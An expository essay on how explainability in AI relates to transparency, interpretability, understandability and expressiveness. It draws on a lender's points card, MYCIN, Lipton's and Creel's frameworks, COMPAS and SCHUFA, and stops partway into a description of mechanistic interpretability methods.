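# How explainability in AI relates to transparency, interpretability, understandability and expressiveness

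## The five terms and the claim that they belong together

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that looks for ways to help people understand what AI systems do and why. Its literature relies on five terms: explainability, transparency, interpretability, understandability and expressiveness. Writers on the subject often call the five closely intertwined and say that nobody can make an intelligent system satisfy one without considering the others. That claim is hard to judge because papers define the terms differently and often use several of them for the same property.

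### Basic vocabulary and a points card

A model is a procedure, often learned from data, that turns inputs into an output. A system is the model and everything around it, including the data feed, the screen, the letter template and the staff who act on the result. Features are the inputs the model uses. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine how much each feature counts.

A lender's points card can serve as a running example. The card has three features: a stable job adds 3 points, an earlier default subtracts 4, and three years at one address add 1. The lender approves a loan at 2 points or more. The three point values and the approval threshold are the card's parameters. An applicant with all three features scores 3 − 4 + 1 = 0, and the lender refuses the loan. Without the default, the same person would score 4 and get the loan.

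That last sentence is a local explanation, since it concerns one decision. A global explanation covers the whole model, and the printed card would be one here. Héder, in a short history of the subject, traces "local" to the mathematical idea that the explanation of one output should also hold for nearby inputs.

A black box is a model that a person cannot see into or finds too complex to follow. If the lender keeps the card in a locked drawer, it is a black box to the applicant, even though it is simple to use. A large neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, with parameters tuned on data) remains a black box to nearly everybody even when its makers publish every parameter. Héder finds the term odd because anyone with access can examine each bit of a learned model. People still don't understand the model, a condition he calls epistemic opacity.

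A post-hoc explanation comes from analysing a finished model rather than reading one built to be readable. Suppose the lender keeps the card private and a consumer group sends in test applications. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of applicant, and the lender approves two of them: people with a stable job and no default, with or without three years at one address. The group can publish a rule, "approve if stable job and no earlier default", that reproduces every decision the lender will ever make with this card. The rule leaves out the address, for which the card awards a point that never changes an outcome. Faithfulness means agreement between an explanation and what the system really does. Whether the rule is faithful depends on whether "what the system does" includes the card's arithmetic as well as its decisions.

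Explanations also have an audience, the person or group who is supposed to understand them. Héder points to P7001, a draft transparency standard from the engineering body IEEE, which distinguishes between users, bystanders and experts such as auditors, accident investigators and advisers in litigation. For example, an applicant may want one sentence about her default, while an auditor wants the card.

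| Term | Working definition | A question about the card |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How far the workings of a system are open to inspection, through access to it and through its form | Will the lender let anyone see the card, and does its layout allow checking? |
| Interpretability | How far a person can assign correct meaning to a model's parts, or to the way it turns inputs into outputs | Does "stable job" mean a permanent contract, or a year with one employer? |
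| Understandability | How far a given audience can come to understand a system or its decisions | Can this applicant work out why she scored 0? |
| Expressiveness | The range of what a model can represent, an explanation language can state, or a system's behaviour can show | Can the card treat last year's default differently from one twenty years old? |
| Explainability | The capacity of a system, or of a tool attached to it, to give an audience information that helps it understand some aspect of the system | Can the lender's system give her information that helps her see why? |

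The "explanation language" in the table is the vocabulary and structure of explanations: rules, feature weights, ordinary sentences.

### From MYCIN to XAI

People wanted machines to explain their conclusions long before the abbreviation existed. Histories usually start with MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that used rules from medical specialists to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed, in LISP code, the rule behind the question the program had just asked the user. At the weekly meetings, his colleagues saw that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

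*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists three things it has already established (the organism's reaction to a stain, its shape and its tolerance of oxygen) and gives the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, weighted 0.8, for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the higher-level goal, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW shows where a finding came from. For the oxygen finding, the program names the rule that supplied it, and for the stain, it says that the user entered the result at question 11. The paper also lists nine kinds of question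 that such a facility should handle, including why the program did not use a piece of information and why it failed to reach a decision.

Two design choices made this possible. The explanation routines had access to the rules and to a running record of the consultation. The project also restricted the rule language to 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English, so programmers could add new rules built from these functions without writing translations for them.

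The explanations were also incomplete, because a MYCIN rule links findings to a conclusion but does not include the mechanism a teacher would supply to explain *why* the conclusion follows. The retrospective calls this missing part "support knowledge" and considers its absence most serious for students, who do not already know most of the rules. The same chapter reports a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanation facilities were the most important requirement for a consultation program. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* suggests that its stand-alone design and the labour of maintaining its rules may be the reasons.

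*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* already links several of the five terms. It describes "system transparency" as an idea that evolved gradually during the project and explanation as a way to provide transparency. It also counts making knowledge understandable as part of the original model.

MYCIN's rules came from people, but a machine learning program finds its own rules, which people may be unable to read. Ryszard Michalski spent much of his career on this problem. In 1983, as *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) recounts, he argued that a learning program needs a criterion, typically simplicity, for choosing among a possibly unlimited number of hypotheses. In *Natural Induction and Conceptual Clustering* (2006), Michalski, Kaufman and colleagues claimed to give accuracy and understandability equal emphasis, and offered their method as a "transparent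 box" in contrast to black boxes.

Their program, AQ21, ranks candidate descriptions by how well they fit the data, keeps those within a set tolerance of the best, and selects the simplest of these. It computes simplicity from complexity scores for logical operators: 4 for an "and", 10 for an "or" and 1 for an equals sign. Run on gene readings from patients with a brain tumour, it produced two rules for recognising tumours that had spread, one with three conditions and one with a single condition. The program measures the length of a formula, so calling its rules understandable assumes that shorter rules are easier to understand. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, this assumption typically goes unchallenged.

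One small experiment challenged a related claim. Michalski's clustering program sorts objects into groups that it can describe in a few words, and its supporters claimed that people would find such groups easier to comprehend. *Machine Learning, Clustering, and Polymorphy* (2013) describes a test with pictures of toy-like trains, which the program had grouped by features such as a short car, a closed top or a jagged top. None of the 13 participants managed to sort the pictures into the program's groups. A test with 13 people and one set of pictures is limited evidence, and someone given the written description might well apply it without trouble. Still, a category can have a short, plain description even if people would not form that category themselves.

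Donald Michie proposed a stricter test in 1988. As *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) summarises him, machine learning meets a weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and a strong one if it also produces hypotheses in symbolic form. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data. This last criterion is tested by measuring the person's performance rather than by assessing the text, as Michalski's list does.

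The vocabulary spread widely after 2016. By then neural networks had overtaken hand-written rules in many tasks, and few people could follow how the networks worked. LIME and SHAP, two post-hoc tools that estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction, appeared in 2016 and 2017. The American defence research agency DARPA started a programme called Explainable AI, and European data-protection law prompted talk of a "right to explanation". In robotics, *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reported a surge of interest over the preceding three years. Engineers, lawyers, psychologists and roboticists brought their own terms to the subject.

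### How people use the words

Wallkötter and colleagues offer the best evidence that some of these words overlap in practice. They reviewed work on embodied agents, meaning robots and simulated characters that interact with people face to face. Their keyword search of a decade of publications found 263 papers. Two of them judged each paper independently, discussed their disagreements, and kept 32. "Transparency" was the most common of the terms in the titles of those papers, with twelve entries in their table. "Explainability" had nine, "expressivity" three and "understandability" two.

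The definitions varied in wording. One group meant by transparency the descriptive quality of an interface; another pair of researchers used "expression" for bringing an agent's hidden information out into the open. Yet the reviewers judged the definitions of transparency, expressivity and understandability to be congruent with those of explainability, because all of them shared three features:

- they refer to a capability of the agent, or to a module of the system;
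- they specify the robot's internal workings, such as its intent, policy or plan, as the thing to explain or signal;
- they take a human being as the target of the explanation.

This is weaker evidence that the words mean the same than it first appears. The search admitted only papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained some form of "transparent", "interpretable" or "explainable", along with terms for an agent and for human involvement, so two of the three shared features were almost required for inclusion. The reviewers also excluded papers that made robots more expressive without considering explainability. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means that every paper on expressivity in the final set was already concerned with explanation. The review therefore doesn't cover other kinds of expressive robot, such as one that wags a tail to seem friendly. It does establish the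 narrower but useful point that, among people who study how robots reveal their inner workings, the choice between "transparency", "expressivity" and "explainability" is largely a matter of habit.

Interpretability has no row in that table, but interviews with specialists in language technology offer a different kind of evidence about how it relates to explainability. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) approached 94 specialists and interviewed 15 between December 2023 and September 2024, asking each to define and distinguish the two terms. Seven of the 15 considered them interchangeable. Ten described explainability as accounting for a model's output, regardless of its inner workings, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself, including its inner workings.

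Those figures do not fit together neatly. Only eight people rejected the idea that the words are interchangeable, so at least two of the seven who accepted it must also have tied explainability to outputs in particular. People may use two words interchangeably in conversation and still distinguish them when an interviewer asks for the difference, especially if they received the questions beforehand, as these participants did. Dhaini and colleagues also noticed that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than academics did. They warn against generalising, however, and both groups are tiny. The paper's list of participants has ten people from industry and five from universities, while its section on limitations gives nine and six.

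The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* reports that neither "explainability" nor "interpretability" has a formal definition in AI. Many researchers use the two interchangeably, while many others insist on a distinction. *What is Interpretability?*, a philosophical paper, treats "interpretability" as the less settled notion because philosophers have worked on explanation for centuries. "Expressiveness" varies most in meaning. Roboticists apply it to behaviour, while *Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Image Classification Problems* uses "expressive power" for the language of an explanation, such as if-then rules, decision trees or weighted sums. Findings about expressive behaviour may therefore not apply to the language of explanations, or the reverse.

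### Four things "intertwined" can mean

The claim that two of these properties are intertwined may refer to any of four relations between them, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The simplest relation is *sameness of meaning*, where two words name one property. Seven of the interviewees held this view of explainability and interpretability. This is a fact about usage, and we can check it by swapping the words and seeing whether anything changes. If nothing does, advice to attend to both adds nothing, because they are the same property.

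A writer may instead *define one property through another*. A widely used definition from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* repeats, defines interpretability as the ability to explain or to give meaning "in understandable terms to a human". Anyone who accepts this definition must agree that an interpretable model offers something understandable. The reverse does not follow, since a lender might send an understandable letter about a decision whose scoring formula makes no sense to anyone. Such links also depend on the definition, so another author can remove them by defining the term differently.

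One property can also be a *practical means* to another. Scott and colleagues call access to MYCIN's knowledge base a prerequisite for explaining its behaviour adequately, and for their design they were surely right. But this is a claim about engineering, and access is not always necessary or sufficient for explanation. The consumer group explained the lender's decisions without ever opening the drawer, and a physician who saw a MYCIN rule in raw LISP had access to it but probably didn't understand it.

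Finally, there may be a *trade-off*, where more of one property means less of another. If the lender's card distinguishes recent defaults from old ones, and steady trades from seasonal ones, it becomes a more expressive model, but it also grows to several pages and fewer applicants will follow it. The trade-off that people in the field mention most is between explainability and performance. Many of the specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed complained that models explainable by design tend to perform worse. Performance is not among the five properties, so this complaint bears on them only where the better performance comes from a more expressive model. *What is Interpretability?* rejects the usual account of the conflict, because on the main philosophical accounts of explanation, a phenomenon does not become less explainable by becoming more complex. If so, complexity may reduce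 how much a person can follow, but not whether an explanation exists.

Two properties can be related in more than one of these ways. They may be linked by definition and also be, in practice, a means and an end. But they cannot be the same property and also trade off against each other. An author who treats explainability and understandability as synonyms, then warns that fuller explanations are harder to understand, has changed the meaning of one of the words. Only practical dependence and trade-offs give a builder a reason to plan for two properties together, either because one will not work without the other or because improving one may damage the other.

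## Transparency and what can be inspected

People may call a lender transparent because it shows others the points card it uses to score applicants (disclosure), or because the card is short and plain enough to follow (readability). A lender can do either without the other. It could publish 90 pages of scoring code that is hard to follow, or keep a simple card secret.

Definitions of transparency often mix disclosure with ease of understanding. *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (Clinciu and Hastie, 2019) collects several. Tomsett and colleagues measure transparency by how much information a system provides about its internal workings, which is mostly a matter of disclosure. A task force on good modelling practice wanted a clear description of a model's equations, parameter values and assumptions, so that interested parties could understand it, which requires both. The dictionaries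 in the survey define "transparent" as clear and easy to understand, with no mention of disclosure. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) likewise applies "black box" both to functions that are too complicated to understand and to proprietary ones.

### Lipton's three levels

Disclosure depends on what an owner releases and to whom. Readability takes more analysis. Most writers start from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which examines the whole model, its parts and its training algorithm separately.

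*Simulatability* applies to the model as a whole. It means that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction. Lipton also describes it as the ability to contemplate the entire model at once. The lender's three-line card fits both descriptions. Scoring an applicant takes two additions and a comparison, and there are only eight kinds of applicant, so a person can go through the card's result for each.

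With 400 yes-or-no lines, the card may fit one description but not the other. A clerk who spends five seconds on each line finishes one applicant in about 33 minutes, which is tedious but perhaps reasonable. But the card distinguishes 2^400 kinds of applicant, a 121-digit number, and nobody can contemplate all of those. The philosopher Creel (2020) makes this point against Lipton in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, noting that someone may be able to trace one path through a program, such as the one that leads straight to an error message, and still be unable to understand the rest.

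Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. The two cards differ in length by about two orders of magnitude, so people could still accept his definition and disagree about the longer card. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to make one prediction. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions along every path has 1,024 end points, but a prediction for one applicant requires answers to only ten questions.

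*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. "Three points for a stable job" qualifies if "stable" is clearly defined. The 400-line card also qualifies if every line is this easy to explain, but not if one line awards points for a ratio that the lender's statisticians built from a dozen other figures. Lipton observes that linear models, which add up weighted features as the card does, often need such engineered inputs to perform as well as neural networks, which usually take raw or lightly processed data. The network may therefore be more transparent in this one respect.

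He also warns against trusting weights that look intuitive. The association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. This problem is especially likely with a long card that has many overlapping lines, where "minus two for renting" may reflect which other lines the lender included as much as anything about tenants.

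*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. For deep networks, he wrote in 2016, nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem. The printed card does not show how its numbers were chosen. If a committee picked the numbers 3, −4 and 1, there is no learning algorithm to understand. If the lender obtained them by logistic regression, the standard statistical method that Lipton reports the American scoring company FICO uses, experts understand the procedure well. Provided that the lender has records of enough past applicants, they understand it equally well for a card of 400 lines, even though a card that long can be hard to simulate.

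Later authors kept the name of this level, algorithmic transparency, but changed its meaning. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define it as the user's ability to understand how the finished model gets from input to output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a model that finds the most similar past case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's three names, but gives algorithmic transparency this newer meaning.

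The change matters because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also treat the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is false under Lipton's definitions. A lender could find its three point values with a search procedure that nobody can analyse, then print them on a card that anyone can work through. The model would be simulatable but not algorithmically transparent. If the lender also labelled the lines X1, X2 and X3, the arithmetic would be just as easy, but the model would not be decomposable because its parts would have no meaning.

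### Algorithm, code and run

Lipton's levels describe a model as a formula and a training method. The lender's card would also run as software on a particular machine, with data from somewhere else, and Creel's scheme covers those layers. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and input data.

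Her examples come from science. Teams build climate models over many years out of smaller models of clouds, oceans and ice, and add local fixes that make the whole model run but have no theoretical motivation. Eventually the description of the algorithm may no longer match what the program does, which reduces functional transparency. In cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model in two standard software packages. They knew the algorithm well, but comparing the results exposed coding errors that the field had been unaware of. In telescopes that hang from balloons, cosmic rays flip bits in the stored data, which can't be discovered by reading the program.

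Creel argues that each of these forms can occur without the others, and the lender's case supports her. An applicant may have the printed card, and an auditor may have read every line of the software, without either knowing that last Tuesday the data feed added a default by someone with the same name to the applicant's file. A person disputing a single decision may well do best to inspect the run.

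COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that if the people who enter them make mistakes at a rate of 1%, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. With exactly 130 independent entries, the share is 73%. At the same rate, errors would affect 3% of three-line cards and 98% of 400-line cards. Longer models are harder to follow, and their users will more often need to follow them to find a mistake.

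### Why a system is opaque

Creel considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people who already have access. She sets aside two other common obstacles, concealment by companies or governments and information that its recipients cannot understand. Burrell had included both in *How the machine thinks*, a 2016 article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. She distinguished three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine learning algorithms together with the scale at which they work.

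Sorting cases of opacity by source is useful because the remedies differ. Secrecy ends when the owner releases the card. Illiteracy calls for teaching or translation, as when MYCIN's developers turned LISP rules into English. Neither remedy removes opacity from scale, so a company can't resolve a complaint about scale by publishing its code. It needs a simpler model or tools that analyse the complicated one.

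Illiteracy fits least well under transparency because it is a fact about the reader. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) gives the example of a simple regression that predicts a country's population. It argues that a reasonably skilled user can follow the model, but that its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson, even though both receive the same disclosure in the same form.

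### A published network and a secret formula

If a company publishes a neural network with a billion parameters, along with the code to run it, the model is fully disclosed. Anyone with a large enough computer can reproduce any output, and researchers can probe the network as they like. But the model is not simulatable by a person, who would need almost 32 years to use each parameter once, even doing one multiplication a second, day and night.

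Creel grants that, given enough time, someone with the weights and the input could trace a smaller network's response to a new image, neuron by neuron, and arrive at the classification. But they still would not know why the network classified the image successfully or how much each neuron contributed, so the learned algorithm remains, in her terms, functionally opaque.

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* criticises the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. This assumption is also misleading for systems other than neural networks. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, discuss symbolic programs, which reason with elements whose meanings a person can read. They argue that modern programs of this kind can hardly be called explainable just because they are symbolic.

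The card in the locked drawer is the reverse case. The lender's clerk can simulate it in seconds, and the applicant could too if allowed to see it.

Outsiders can try to reconstruct a secret formula from its outputs, as the consumer group did with eight test applications, but real formulas are harder to reconstruct. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Seeing the formula would settle whether race is an input. COMPAS takes too many factors to be a pure example of a short secret formula. But Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does, which makes it hard to defend the secrecy as necessary for accuracy.

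Credit scoring in Germany recently became at least partly open to inspection. SCHUFA, the credit bureau whose scores affect loans, phone contracts and purchases on account, long kept its formula secret. In March 2026 it introduced a score that people can calculate themselves. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the twelve criteria and their points, including up to 264 for a record without payment problems, up to 94 for many years at the same address, 55 for having a mortgage and 38 for a completed identity check. The twelve maximum values add up to 999, the top of the scale, so a reader can confirm that the list accounts for every positive point.

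SCHUFA opened its scoring formula to inspection and simplified it at the same time. The previous score used around 100 criteria, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), so publishing that formula unchanged would have disclosed it in a form that was much harder to read. *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet* (Vogt, 2026) reports that 83% of people still stayed in the same class as under the earlier score for banks.

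SCHUFA, though, disclosed only one model. At the end of September 2026, Hesse wrote that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had found others in use beside it, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA rejects the criticism that it lacks transparency (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026). Businesses also have until the end of 2028 to switch to the new score. *Neuer Schufa Score*, published shortly after the launch, reported that about a quarter of those using the old industry scores had done so. The bank also considers other information, such as income, and makes the final decision. An applicant may therefore recompute her score exactly without knowing whether the bank looked at it. A claim of disclosure needs to specify which model was disclosed and whether it is the one in use.

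### Whether transparency is a separate property

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent "if by itself it is understandable". On that definition, transparency seems to be understandability restricted to models that need no added explanation, and it also depends on the audience. They say that logistic regression meets all three levels of transparency but may need post-hoc explanation for people without training, so it falls into both categories, depending on who has to interpret it. The lender's card would then be more or less transparent depending on who read it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, identifies the ambiguity behind this, since writers use "transparency" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for the epistemic situation of the people who deal with it.

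Defenders of a separate notion of transparency can reply that access and form can be checked without testing anyone. An auditor can check whether the lender released the card, and can count its lines, its calculations and the inputs that statisticians derived from other inputs. A proof can show whether training leads to a unique solution. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede much of this. They consider it hard to judge objectively whether someone has understood something, but think people could objectively measure how far a model's internals can be explained, for instance by counting its parameters after simplifying it.

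The reply works less well for Lipton's levels as he worded them, since "reasonable time" and "intuitive explanation" both refer to people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measures simulatability by whether human subjects can reproduce a model's output within a reasonable margin of error and time. There is no fixed protocol for measuring this. An earlier study measured how far people's estimates fell from the output of a linear model, while this one counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula. The two methods might rank the same formulas differently.

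The reply therefore works for access and counts, but not for the cut-off. Counting can show how many lines a model has, but only evidence about people can show that 400 are too many. Rudin, for example, justifies her preference for sparse models with the psychological finding that humans can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. If transparency means how far a system's workings are open to inspection, it is a matter of degree and remains distinct from understandability. Calling a model "transparent" without qualification adds a judgement about what its readers can manage, which needs support from experiments with readers.

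## Interpretability and what the parts mean

Interpretability concerns the correct meaning of a model's parts, or of the way it turns inputs into outputs. If the lender prints the codes X1, X2 and X3 on its points card instead of descriptions, an applicant who has all three can still work out that the lender will refuse her, but she cannot tell whether X2 means an earlier default, a postcode or her age.

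Published definitions of interpretability differ on what it is a property of. *Explainability Through Systematicity* points out that some centre on models and others on their outputs. Others bring in the observer, or the translation between the two. The coded card helps distinguish these definitions because it counts as interpretable under some but not others.

### Three definitions

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) starts from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and defines a machine learning system's interpretability as its ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. A lender could therefore make its system interpretable by handing out a key to the three codes, without changing the card. The definition also barely distinguishes interpretability from explainability, since a system can meet it by explaining.

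Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three kinds of test for whether a system has this ability. In the most demanding, experts do their real work with the system, as when doctors use it to make diagnoses. In a less demanding kind, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input, or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. The least demanding involves no people, only a score such as the number of features a model uses or Michalski's complexity points for logical operators. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the score.

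The applicant with the coded card would do perfectly on the prediction task. She could also say that without X2 she would score 4 and get the loan, but she would not know what to do about it. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) lists a definition, from earlier work by Kim and others, of interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's decisions. The coded card is fully interpretable on that definition, which suggests that prediction is a better test of whether someone can follow a model than of whether she knows what its parts stand for.

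Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". He calls this the interpretability of a model, but the definition describes a relation between a model, a decision and an observer. A clerk who knows the codes and an applicant who doesn't will find the same card interpretable to different degrees. It is hard to say whether the applicant understands the cause of her refusal. On the counterfactual view of causation that Miller reviews, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The applicant knows that she would not have been refused without X2, so she can identify the cause by its code, but she doesn't know what the code stands for.

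Biran and Cotton's definition has changed as others have cited it. In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) compare 16 earlier taxonomies. They describe Biran and Cotton's view of interpretability as whether a human can understand the system's operations, which is broader than the original focus on the cause of one decision. They also list six works that equate "interpretable" with "explainable" and eight that separate the two. Miller is among the six and Biran and Cotton are among the eight, even though Miller says he is using Biran and Cotton's definition.

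Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define an interpretation as a mapping from something abstract, such as a category that a network predicts, into a domain that people can make sense of, such as images or text. Undocumented input features are not such a domain, so the coded card does not meet this definition. They define an explanation as the collection of features in the readable domain that contributed to the decision on a given example.

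One way to build such a mapping is to search for the input that most strongly activates the network's output for a category, and show people the result. Montavon and colleagues tried this with a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. The network classified every resulting picture with full certainty, but the pictures looked sharp and realistic only when the search also used a second model of what digits normally look like. Some of the pictures' readability therefore came from the second model. Montavon and colleagues warn that if this model fits its own data too closely, it can hide the first network's mistakes. People can misread a concept even when it is shown in a readable domain, which is why the working definition above requires *correct* meaning.

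### Interpretation as an operation on explanations

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that neural networks remain explainable however complicated they become. They then define interpretation as something people do to an explanation.

One example is a network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. Its developers trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 images. It agreed with expert assessments on 77% of images across four categories in testing, and on 90% in clinical use. According to Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 account, to explain an event is to deduce it from at least one law together with some facts. On this account, one can explain why the network classified an image as "dense" by listing every weight in the network and every pixel value in the image, adding the rule that an image goes into its most probable category, and calculating the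 result. A bigger network can be explained in the same way, with a longer list.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher make the same case for three other accounts of explanation. A statistical explanation cites facts that make an outcome probable. For example, the training procedure and training images explain why the network is usually right. A causal explanation traces signals through the network. A mechanistic explanation describes the network's parts, what they do and how their arrangement produces the result. An explanation with more signals or parts is longer and harder to follow, but it is still an explanation. They conclude that complexity reduces understanding, which depends partly on the person, but does not reduce explainability.

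Interpretation turns an explanation that someone finds hard to follow into a more understandable one. One way is to replace symbols with their meanings. If the explanation of the mammogram result mentions a variable *v*, someone can find out what *v* means and write "radiologically white tissue" instead. A key to the lender's codes would do the same for the card. Another way is to explain fewer cases. If only positive inputs matter, a network that computes the absolute value of a number can be explained with a simpler rule, "return the input". One can also replace the network with a simpler model whose outputs are close to the network's, or with an equivalent model in a more familiar form. These two replacements have limits in practice. A decision tree can copy a network as closely as anyone likes, but *What is Interpretability?* notes that copies of useful networks tend to be very large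 trees, and that cutting them back makes them less accurate.

The claim that complexity never makes a thing less explainable depends on which accounts of explanation one includes, and it fails on a fifth account that Prasetya adds in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*. On this account, due mainly to Philip Kitcher, a theory explains by letting us derive many kinds of phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, cover planets, projectiles and tides. The mammogram network needs a premise for every weight and covers only images of breast tissue, so Prasetya concludes that it gives no unifying explanation.

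Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a less unifying explanation is less impressive but still an explanation. They add that research on networks does unify, because the same training methods and designs recur across many tasks. But a general account of how networks learn does not tell a patient why this network classified her tissue as dense. Their first point depends on whether Kitcher's account sets a minimum degree of unification. Prasetya says that explanation comes in degrees on this account and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but he insists that some cases clearly fall short. Both sides agree that it is better to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are.

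Another premise is that accounts of explanation from the natural sciences carry over to models. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* observes that philosophers developed these accounts primarily for concrete phenomena, while others describe deep networks as mathematical models. This difference matters for the deductive account because it requires a law. "All ferrous metals are attracted to magnets" applies to any piece of iron, but a list of weights describes only one network. If one drops the requirement for a law, the remaining claim is that anyone with the weights and the input can deduce each output in full. Few people who complain about black boxes would deny this. They want an explanation that somebody can use. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher agree that such an explanation is missing, and they call its absence a lack of understanding.

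Some philosophers hold that an explanation must be understandable to its audience, so a derivation nobody can follow does not count. *What is Interpretability?* disagrees, arguing that although understanding requires an explanation, it does not follow that an explanation must produce understanding. The logic is sound, but it will not persuade someone who uses "explanation" only for what its audience understands, because that disagreement is about the meaning of the word.

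The account of interpretation also has gaps. It requires an approximation to be similar to the original on some measure, but doesn't specify how similar. ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS scores was an approximation, and it may have given weight to race, which the real formula does not use. The account also requires a starting explanation. The consumer group that worked out "approve if stable job and no earlier default" never had one, unless the card in the locked drawer counts as an explanation that the group interpreted without seeing it.

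### Finding and labelling parts inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks by identifying their internal parts, working out what these represent and tracing how they produce an output. It is the hardest case for any definition that involves the meaning of parts. The lender who printed X2 knows what it stands for, but a network's numbers are set by training, and nobody labels what they represent. Montavon and colleagues deliberately leave mechanistic understanding out of their definitions.

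Neurons, the network's individual units, are the obvious parts to label. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reviews early successes with image-processing networks. Neurons in the lower layers respond to edges and textures, and some in higher layers respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a cartoon or a written word. The paper also cautions that assigning meaning to single units is often subjective. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more patterns than it has neurons by letting the patterns overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition.

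Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) get around this problem in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by letting the user first choose a concept, such as stripes, and then representing it as a direction in the network's internal state. They then calculate how much a small step in that direction changes the score for "zebra". The user doesn't have to guess what the direction means, but the method can only test concepts that someone has thought of.

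More recent work first breaks the network's activity into internal patterns, then labels them. Researchers also call these patterns features, but they are not inputs like the features on the lender's card. For a language model, the procedure goes roughly as follows.

1. *Break the activity into internal features.* Researchers train a second network to express the first one's activity through a long list of units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two designs. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity at one point in the model. A transcoder imitates what one of the model's processing blocks does to its input.

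2. *Substitute the transcoders for the blocks.* A transcoder never imitates its block perfectly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the remedy: add a correction equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong on this particular input. The altered model then behaves exactly like the original, but only on that input.

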